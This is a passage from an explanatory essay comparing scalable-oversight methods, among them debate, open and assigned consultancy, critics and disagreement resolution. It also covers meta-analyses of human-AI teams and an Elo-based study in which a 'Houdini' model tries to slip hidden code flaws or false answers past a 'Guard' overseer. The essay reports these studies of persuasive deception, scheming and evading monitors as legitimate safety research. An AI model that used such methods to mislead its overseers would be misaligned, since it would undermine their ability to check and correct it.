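He also thinks open consultancy can beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge rates cases for true answers 52% convincing on average and cases for false answers 48%, but each rating varies unpredictably by about 20 points. A debate compares the two cases, so the true answer wins only about 56% of the time. An open consultant that can't predict the variation earns the most by always choosing the true answer, so it is always right. This assumes that reading the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing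 each one is, which Roger concedes is somewhat unrealistic.

An open consultant also has an advantage on questions that need a long calculation, because it can do the calculation and then defend whatever answer comes out. A consultant with an assigned answer has less reason to calculate openly, because half the time the result will contradict that answer.

Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY if the researchers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning. For GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, he gave 50%. The DeepMind study didn't test this prediction, because Kenton and colleagues did no training. They kept only the assigned consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

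Roger's method would also stop working if the judge learned to defer to the consultant. A judge who noticed that the consultant usually chose the correct side might give every case the top score, and then true and false answers would earn the same reward. To prevent this, she has to rate each case as if the side had been picked at random.

Akbir Khan, the 2024 debate study's first author, disagreed in the comments. He argued that *T* and *F* are not fixed properties of the arguments, because how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and on what else she hears. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw either one alone would accept it. In a debate she has to choose between them, and comparing them exposes the false one.

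Khan therefore sees no reason to expect *T* to exceed *F* when a non-expert judge hears only one side. If false answers are more convincing, open consultancy rewards a scheming model for lying every time, while random assignment makes it argue for the truth in half the cases. He accepts open consultancy as a better baseline for AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are scheming. The difficulty in AI control, he says, comes from the scheming and a limited budget for checking, whereas in scalable oversight it comes from the judge's lack of expertise.

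Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate for very capable models, largely because the way arguments interact often matters. But he thought only experiments could show when, and on which tasks, the interaction starts to matter. He also conceded that he may have overstated open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy.

Khan's example doesn't refute Roger's argument by itself. A judge might find both arguments about the square root of 3 convincing, but training would still favour the true one if she found it even slightly more convincing. The ensembled consultancy results give a rough idea of how often that happens. Averaging the judge's two separate ratings selects the right answer exactly when *T* is greater than *F*, so a score of 72% means that *T* was greater for about 72% of the questions.

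By that measure, Khan's claim that judges can't separate truth from falsehood without a comparison is too strong, at least for questions about stories. But Roger's condition failed on more than a quarter of the questions, and on those a consultant that could predict the judge's reactions perfectly would defend the wrong answer. The consultant was also a small model, and the judge could rely on genuine quotations from the story, while a layperson reading a false proof has nothing similar.

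Julian Michael objected to a different part of Roger's comparison. He thinks open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which a model trained to debate also picks the answer it expects to win with, then defends it against the next most likely one. Kenton and colleagues included a version of open debate in their study.

### A judge who never disagrees

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Today's models are mostly truthful, so OpenTrust would beat any method that relies on a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. In their trials on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

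The same problem affects open consultancy whenever judges are inclined to agree. In the DeepMind study, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a text the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images. Judges who always agreed would have had the same scores. Kenton and colleagues report that their judges were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Such a judge would do better by always agreeing. If she accepts 90% of the consultant's answers regardless of whether they are right, she scores about 77% on the questions without a text, rather than 84%.

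For their own measure of how much a method favours truth-telling, Sudhir's team run each question twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one, and record how far the judge believes it each time. The agent score difference is the gap between the two:

agent score difference = log *T* − log *F*

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the model, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and OpenTrust no longer looks good.

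Sudhir and colleagues used a variant based on the Brier score, equal to 2 × (*T* − *F*). They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The last column below converts their scores into the average probability the judge gave to the correct answer when the model argued equally often for each side.

| What the judge had | Agent score difference | Average probability given to the correct answer |
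|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 1.24 | 81% |
| One written argument | 1.23 | 81% |
| A conversation with a consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57 to 59% |

The judge did far worse after talking with a consultant than it did unaided. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation gave the consultant more opportunity to manipulate the judge. But they also instructed the consultant differently, telling it that its arguments didn't have to be correct, and this may explain part of the drop. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting consultancy from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Both teams used language models as judges, so neither result shows how a conversation would affect a person.

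As converted in the last column, their score ranks methods in the same order as the average probability a judge gives to the correct answer under assigned consultancy. This also weakens their criticism that earlier studies were wrong to compare debate with assigned consultancy on judge accuracy. The criticism has more force against open consultancy, where a high score may show only that the current model is usually truthful.

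### What a study should report

No single baseline answers every question about a method, but a study can report several with little extra work, including the unaided judge, the model alone and free chat. When the judge can't see the source text, almost any method that quotes from it will beat her unaided score, so Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge did with the full text. Full deference and open consultancy are also worth reporting. Full deference is the score a judge would get by accepting whatever the model says during the procedure itself. It can differ from the model's score alone, because a model may change its answer in conversation or receive only part of the question. Under assigned consultancy, it is 50% by design. Open consultancy shows how well the judge does when the model chooses an answer and tries to persuade her of it. For a fair comparison with debate,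 she should have a similar amount to read in both, which is why Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits.

Assigned consultancy is still useful as a separate test of whether judges can resist persuasion. Studies that use it should report how often judges accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones, not only the average. Readers can then estimate how well the same judges would do with a model that is right 75% or 95% of the time. The estimate will be too high if that model's own mistakes are harder to catch than the assigned wrong answers.

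## Do debate and other structured schemes beat the baseline?

Debate has beaten assigned consultancy in most experiments that compared them, whether the judges were people or models. There is much less evidence that debate beats a model arguing for the answer it would choose itself, and that evidence comes from experiments with weaker models as judges. The debate experiments did not include free chat, so they can be compared with the 2022 result only indirectly.

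### Early experiments on unread stories

In the first experiments, as Kenton and colleagues recount, people debated questions from the QuALITY reading test in one or two turns, and the arguments didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy.

Longer debates did better. In the 2023 New York University study, Michael and colleagues had human debaters quote from a story that the human judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single consultant who argued for an assigned answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate gave no advantage.

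The ten-point lead depends on how often the consultant defends a wrong answer. Judges rejected 60% of the human consultants' wrong answers, so to average 74% they must have accepted about 88% of the right ones. Let *a* be the share of right answers that judges accept, *r* the share of wrong answers they reject, and *D* the accuracy of debate. A consultant who chose its own answer would match debate if it were right on this share of the questions:

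*m* = (*D* − *r*) / (*a* − *r*)

With the figures above, *m* is (84 − 60) / (88 − 60), or about 86%. An honest consultant who had read the story would probably be right more often than that, so the judges might have done better by listening to one honest expert than to two opponents. This assumes the judges would catch honest mistakes as often as assigned falsehoods, which is probably optimistic. But if the experts had been inclined to lie whenever they could get away with it, debate would still have scored 84%, while open consultancy would have scored lower.

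Khan and colleagues' 2024 study used language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges. The judges again couldn't see the story. People scored 60% unaided and 88% after a debate, while model judges scored 48% and 76%. Both kinds of judge did worse with an assigned consultant than with a debate.

Most importantly, the researchers found that more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. To make the arguments more persuasive, they had a model write many versions of each one and kept those that another model rated as most convincing. A more persuasive consultant is also more persuasive when defending a falsehood, and the judge hears no opposing argument.

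In all these experiments, the judge lacked a text that the debaters could quote. Debate may have worked well there mainly because the debaters showed the judge the right passage. An overseer may instead have all the facts but be unable to follow the reasoning.

### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues ran tests on nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing and four models as judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On three tasks, the arguing model could see a text that the judge could not. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the arguing model.

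Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, judges also scored higher with debate than alone, but no higher than judges who could read the text. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Neither extra turns nor step-by-step reasoning by the judge made much difference.

The study also compared open consultancy with what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly and the other opposes it. Judges agreed with the first debater less often than with an open consultant. They were much more accurate in open debate when the model had chosen a wrong answer, but a little less accurate when it had chosen a right one, because the opponent sometimes talked them out of it.

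The better method overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. On questions without a text, the consultant gave about five right answers for every wrong one, so for each point open debate lost when the model was right, it would have to gain more than five points when the model was wrong. The consultant was wrong more often on the image questions, so a gain of two and a half points would be enough there.

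If developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, more than overall accuracy matters. Verdicts from open consultancy, where wrong answers convinced judges as often as right ones, could reinforce the model's mistakes, and verdicts from open debate would do this less. The researchers also suspect that their model judges were at a disadvantage, since developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge arguments. They suggest repeating the study with people.

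### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman et al. used human judges and chose COVID-19 as the subject, on which many people already had firm opinions. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks.

GPT-4o argued either as two debaters or as one consultant with an assigned answer. The researchers gave it reference sources to cite, so it again had information that the judges lacked. Judges said whether they thought the claim was true, asked questions over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

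| Share of right answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 among sceptical ones, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. Most of this difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

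Much of debate's advantage came from judges abandoning fewer right answers. Mainstream judges changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate (lower is better), while a judge who claimed 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25.

How well judges did in consultancy depended on which side the consultant was defending.

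| Share of right answers after consultancy | Judge started out right | Judge started out wrong | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant defended the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% | 84% |
| Consultant defended the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% | 37% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong one. This is worrying for anyone who expects people to resist a dishonest model. But by the same formula, applied to the last column, GPT-4o would have needed to choose the right side on only about 70% of the claims for open consultancy to match debate.

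If GPT-4o had been right on 85% of the questions, judges would have scored about 77% by listening to it alone. Even if they had caught none of its mistakes, they would have scored 71%, still slightly more than after a debate. Debate's ten-point lead is therefore useful to someone who fears that the model will deceive her, but it doesn't show that she should prefer a debate to an adviser that tries to answer correctly and usually does.

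Rahman et al. also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. By default, it scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people. It scored 78.5% when the researchers gave it personas based on their participants and told the debaters about those personas. GPT-4o was also the debater, so these figures are weak evidence about whether a weaker judge can oversee a stronger model.

### Controlling for what people already believed

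A judge can score well after a debate just because she already knew the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried to separate the effect of the debate from what people already believed. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D printing of human organs, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each.

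Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone has developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government paid for exploratory research and decided such flights weren't viable. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, participants chose again.

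The researchers aimed for a group in which about half the people held the wrong general belief, to see both how often an argument corrected people and how often it misled them. Claude Opus 4.5 did all the arguing. It had no hidden text to quote, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up. Each person judged only one case.

| | Assigned consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
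| Right before | 51.25% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.75% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Average confidence before | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| Average confidence after | 73.4 | 67.9 |

The consultancy figures, 51.25% and 48.75%, come from the 80 human judges. The same paper has similar figures for Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. The researchers instructed it to hold a true or a false general belief, and it then went from 51.5% to 48%.

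Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but consultancy more often misled people who had started out right, as it had among Rahman's mainstream judges. This is partly because about half of the consultants were assigned a false answer. Consultancy also raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate.

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028, after correction for the number of tests). The comparison between the two groups is less certain. By a rough calculation from the published figures, their final scores differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. Their improvements differ by 19 points in favour of debate, with a margin of about 17. But the debate group started below chance and so had more room to improve. It also earned more, about £17 an hour on average, compared with £11.50.

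The rules may also have made the false side easier to refute. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently with one of the general statements, to keep the two sides from drifting into agreement. The debater defending the false statement about American policy therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed, and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Its opponent could refute this just by mentioning Concorde. A debater allowed to choose its own false claim would probably have chosen one that was harder to disprove.

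Human judges were still right only 57.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debater, got about 85% of these questions right when asked directly. Someone who just wanted the right answer would have done far better to ask that model than to judge a debate between two copies of the stronger one. If an open consultant were right 95% of the time, judges could match the debate result by accepting only about 61% of its right answers, even if they caught none of its mistakes.

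Debate did give people some idea of which answers to trust. Carro and colleagues pooled judgments from people who had read debates and found that 61% were right overall. Of the 28% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. An overseer could accept these and send the other 72% to an expert, but a quarter of the answers she accepted would still be wrong.

Combining judges helped too. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65% with votes weighted by confidence. When other participants discussed the question after reading a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%, but their confidence rose by another five points.

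Model judges gained much less from debate, perhaps because they already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. It fell about eight points after consultancy, so with this judge debate didn't clearly beat even the assigned baseline. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, worse than guessing.

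Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would fit the results with hidden stories and with the human judges here, who knew little about the topics. If they're right, debate may help less when the judge has the information but can't work out what follows from it.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy as its main baseline. The judges were all weaker models than the ones that argued. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. A program could check every answer, and the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

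In the consultancy condition, a model called the proposer wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model acted as a critic. It read the solution, decided whether it agreed, and then argued for its view. Unlike the opponent in Kenton's open debate, it didn't have to attack a solution it thought was right. The judge then marked the solution correct or incorrect.

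The researchers compared the methods on macro-F1 instead of accuracy, which can reward a judge who approves everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The score for "correct" combines the share of correct solutions that the judge approves with the share of approved solutions that are correct, and the score for "incorrect" is calculated the same way. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only about 43 out of 100.

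| Arguing model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

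In the first pairing, the judge scored 69 after consultancy and 83 after debate. In all three successful pairings, debate lowered judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points without making them reject many more right ones. Kenton's judges had become more accurate on wrong answers but slightly less accurate on right ones. The critic's freedom to agree may explain this difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

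Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the three successes from the two failures. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge seeing only the solution, and in the two failed pairings the critic wasn't. The judge also had to check the critic's claims for itself. After open consultancy, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic had said.

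These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A developer could still test both conditions before relying on a critic, by measuring whether the critic beats the judge on problems with known answers and then reading some of the judge's reasoning.

In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's own, so the critic's verdicts alone would have given about equally accurate labels. The reason to keep the judge is that the critic may not be trustworthy. The experiment didn't test that case, because none of its critics was trying to mislead anyone.

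Debate's lead over consultancy also depended on the judge's instructions and strength. In the first pairing, the judge had instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to demand a concrete failing example before rejecting a solution. Removing these and similar instructions raised the consultancy score from 69 to 77 but barely changed the debate score, so debate's lead fell by about half, to 7.3 points. With the original instructions but a judge as strong as the proposer, the lead was 3.3 points.

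### Does it help if the advisers answer each other?

Debate gives the judge a second opinion and an exchange of arguments, but the exchange seems to add little. When Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first statement, the scores were about the same as after a full debate. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, debate beat double consultancy by only two points.

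A second consultant isn't always enough, however. When Elasky and colleagues added one that wrote and defended its own solution, one judge's score rose by two points, which could be chance, and another's fell by almost six. Two consultants who write separate solutions may never discuss each other's mistakes, whereas Arnesen's two consultants always defended opposite answers to the same question, so each gave the judge reasons to doubt the other.

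In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got better results by letting the advisers change their answers. They gave two strong models difficult multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. The judges were the weaker models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no model had a text that the others couldn't see.

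In a method called disagreement resolution, each adviser reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the claim or reasoning step on which the disagreement depends. It then reconsiders its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other adviser's. The process ends when the advisers agree, or after five turns. The judge then reads the conversation and chooses an answer.

| Who decided, and with what help | Average accuracy |
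|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate adviser alone | 64.6% |

Debate did worse than double consultancy, in which the judge sees two independent arguments. It came out ahead in only four of the 12 combinations of test, judge and advisers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that weak judges find it hard to decide between sophisticated opposing arguments. With stronger judges, disagreement resolution no longer did better than debate.

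Disagreement resolution beat the other two methods on average, but it didn't beat the more accurate adviser alone. That comparison isn't quite fair, because someone has to know which adviser is better. But in each pair, the same model did better on all three tests, so a trial on questions with known answers would have been enough to identify it.

The judge also contributed very little to these results. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and acknowledge that both their method and debate are vulnerable if a model is deceptive.

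Even honest advisers can agree on the wrong answer, and if one talks the other out of the right answer, the judge can no longer choose between the two. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest test, judges advised by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 38% after disagreement resolution and 57% after double consultancy.

### Critiques and other forms of help

A model-written critique uses far fewer resources than a debate, and results with a single critic suggest it may provide most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but critics also invented flaws. In the OpenAI study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The study doesn't show whether contractors would have done as well in a free conversation with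 the same model.

People over-rely on some kinds of help more than others. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the model's verdicts caused over-reliance but its evidence alone did not. A critique usually contains both a verdict and something to check. A reviewer can check a critique that includes an input on which a program fails by running the program, but if the critique is only that the program looks unreliable, she has to decide whether to trust the critic, as the gpt-oss judge seems to have done.

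### Human judges and a model that picks its own answer

Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no scheme shown to beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The more recent experiments described here don't show one either. Carro and colleagues used human judges and a recent frontier model, but assigned the consultant its answer. Elasky and colleagues let the model choose its answer, but used other models as judges, as did Jiang and colleagues. The closest comparison with human judges may be Recchia and colleagues' test of arguments for both answers, which found no clear gain over free chat alone.

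A direct test would need many more judgments than most of these studies collected. If people were right 75% of the time after open consultancy and 80% after a debate, researchers would need about 1,100 independent answers under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rahman et al. had 448 sessions per method, and Carro et al. had 92 people in their main debate condition. Those samples were large enough to detect debate's advantage over a consultant that is wrong half the time, but its advantage over one that is usually right would probably be smaller.

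## Does the baseline hold up as models improve and questions get harder?

These experiments tested particular models on particular questions, and the results may change with the next model. "Scaling" oversight can mean the model becomes more capable, the questions become harder, or the gap between the model and its judge widens. These changes usually happen together, but they affect a judge in different ways.

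Suppose a woman uses a model to answer questions about contract law. If she switches to a better model and asks the same questions, the answers contain fewer mistakes, but the model is further ahead of her. If she keeps the old model and asks harder questions, she and the model both do worse. If she hands the job to a colleague who has never studied law, the gap between user and model widens even though the model and the questions stay the same. People will probably give better models harder questions. Accuracy could then stay at 75% for years while users become less able to tell which answers are wrong.

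No study with human judges has varied all three in a controlled way. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) came close to varying everything except the questions, but it used models as judges.

| Study | Model giving the answers or arguments | Questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | One model | Two tests, not sorted by difficulty | Non-experts |
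| Chang and colleagues | Two models | Three levels of mathematics, plus physics and moral scenarios | Ordinary users |
| Recchia and colleagues | One model per experiment | Chosen so that people knew little | Non-experts |
| Kenton and colleagues | Several, mainly Gemini Pro 1.5 | Nine tasks | Four models |
| Engels and colleagues | 13 models (in debate) | The same 20 from each of four tests | The same 13 models |

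The mathematics questions in Chang and colleagues' ChatBench study come closest to testing plain conversation on harder questions. People using GPT-4o scored lower than the model itself, and the gap grew from 7 points on elementary questions to 21 on college questions. People using the weaker Llama scored about as well as Llama did.

Switching from Llama to GPT-4o raised the model's own score by 11, 21 and 32 points at the three levels, from elementary to college, but raised its users' scores by only 6 to 8 points. Users therefore got a smaller share of the model's gain on harder questions. The ban on pasting may explain part of this, since college questions are probably harder to retype than elementary ones. The people assigned to the two models also weren't equally good at college mathematics.

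### When the model is the stronger partner

Researchers outside scalable oversight have been comparing people, AI systems and combinations of the two for years. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems weren't generative AI. A second synthesis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers.

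Both report their results as Hedges' *g*, which puts studies that measured accuracy, speed and quality on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. A *g* of −0.5 means the combination did worse by half a standard deviation.

| People working with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
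| People alone (2024) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone (2024) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI (2024) | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people (2024) | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone (2026) | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone (2026) | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

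People did better with AI than alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever partner was stronger. The third and fourth rows matter most for oversight because they show that combinations beat both partners when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

One study in the 2024 meta-analysis shows this. Its tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

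The hotel review figures are almost the same as those from Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, where participants would also have done better by copying the model's answers.

This pattern is a problem for scalable oversight, which deals with cases where the model is stronger than the person. If the pattern holds over time, each improvement in the model will move more tasks from the group where people improve the result to the group where they make it worse. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in the chat baseline.

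The 2022 chat experiment is one exception to this pattern. On the QuALITY reading test, the model did better than unaided people, but people working with the model did better still. Results also varied across the 106 experiments far more than chance would explain, so an average of −0.54 doesn't predict the result of any one task.

The meta-analysis also did not follow the same task as AI improved. It compared tasks where people outperformed AI with tasks where AI outperformed people, and those tasks may differ in other ways. Compared with people working alone, a stronger AI did help people more, with a gain of 0.74 where the AI was better. Someone who upgrades her model will probably give better answers than before, but her own contribution to those answers is likely to shrink or turn negative.

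The 2026 synthesis doesn't support earlier signs that the losses were fading. Those signs came from the 2024 meta-analysis, which, as Recchia and colleagues point out, found no clear effect in either direction when it looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The average loss in the 2026 synthesis is slightly larger than in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the intervals overlap too much for the difference to indicate a trend.

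That later estimate has large caveats. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured the AI alone, so the rest couldn't show whether the person was helping. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The paper also doesn't report whether the losses were again concentrated where the AI was stronger. It gives that split only for gains over people alone, which were again larger when the AI was stronger.

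AI agents also did nearly all of the work, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. The synthesis also covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used models well behind current ones.

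### Rating overseers and models as opponents

Meta-analyses have to take whatever combinations of people and AI other researchers happened to test. Engels and colleagues instead set out to measure how oversight changes with ability. They treat it as a game between a Guard, who is the overseer, and a Houdini, who tries to get something past the Guard. They had language models of different strengths play both parts against each other and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*:

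probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games. Each model gets a separate rating for each role, because a model can be good at deceiving others but bad at noticing deception.

The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, measured by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected the line to be flat for models too weak to play the game at all, rise steadily as models improved, and flatten again once better play was impossible, as it is for a perfect player of noughts and crosses. They confirmed this shape in a simple counting game, then measured the slopes in four games meant to resemble oversight.

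In the debate game, the model under oversight argued both sides of a question over three rounds, and a judge acted as the Guard. On three of the four tests from which the researchers took questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at getting judges to choose the wrong answer. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, the ratings for both skills changed little with capability.

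Stronger debaters fooled judges no more often than weaker ones, but the same model also argued for the true answer, so any gain in persuasiveness helped both sides. The researchers call this an expected result. A person talking with a single model has no second model arguing the other way, and Khan and colleagues found that a more persuasive consultant makes judges less accurate.

Human overseers can't count on the upward trend for stronger judges, because their abilities will stay roughly the same, while a model that judges debates can be replaced with a better one next year. The relevant trend for human judges is the one for stronger debaters.

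Kenton and colleagues had also calculated Elo ratings for debaters and found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate on a range of tasks, even when the judge was a weaker model. The effect was smaller than in earlier work. With only 20 questions per test, Engels and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, so the two results don't conflict much.

Their paper also estimates that oversight of a model 400 points above its overseer in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The strongest and weakest models in the study were also only 274 points apart, so the 400-point estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data.

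Those estimates already allow for overseeing in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages helps only if it makes each one much easier. For example, the final model might be 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with both skills rising point for point with general ability. If the game favours Guards enough for the first overseer to match the final model, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time. With two stages, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. If the game favours neither side, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time, and two stages both succeed 6% of the time.

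Another of the four games shows how easily a more capable model can be mistaken for a model that is harder to catch. Houdini had to insert a hidden flaw into a program without the Guard noticing, and stronger models won more often. This was because their flaws worked more often. Once a flaw did work, a stronger model's was no more likely to escape notice than a weaker model's. (The flaws were often obvious to people, which may be why.)

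### The objection about difficulty

Recchia and colleagues raise a different problem with the debate result. The questions stayed equally difficult, so the stronger judges may have done better because they already knew more of the answers or were better readers, rather than because they were better at weighing the arguments.

The study by Kenton and colleagues gives some support for this. When judges had the same information as the debaters, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone. In such cases, a judge's score after a debate mostly reflects what it could do without one. A stronger judge would then get a higher rating as a Guard even if it ignored the debaters.

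The objection is weaker for QuALITY, where the judge couldn't read the story and so couldn't already know the answer. Better reading comprehension could still help, because the judge has to work out what a few quoted sentences imply.

Researchers could give each judge only questions that it answers no better than chance on its own. If stronger judges still did better after a debate, their advantage would have to come from how they used the debate. Researchers could then repeat the test with harder questions. Skill at answering questions doesn't reliably predict skill at checking answers. Recchia's team cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could solve the problem from scratch.

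The same check would work for the chat baseline. The 2022 participants probably knew many of the MMLU answers already. Someone who repeated that experiment with a better model and the same questions would learn what happens as models improve, but very little about what happens when people can no longer follow the subject.

### Tests that leading models have outgrown

A more basic problem with repeating the 2022 experiment today is that sandwiching requires a model that experts can still outperform, as they could then. Leading models have since outscored the experts on a test designed to be much harder than MMLU or QuALITY.

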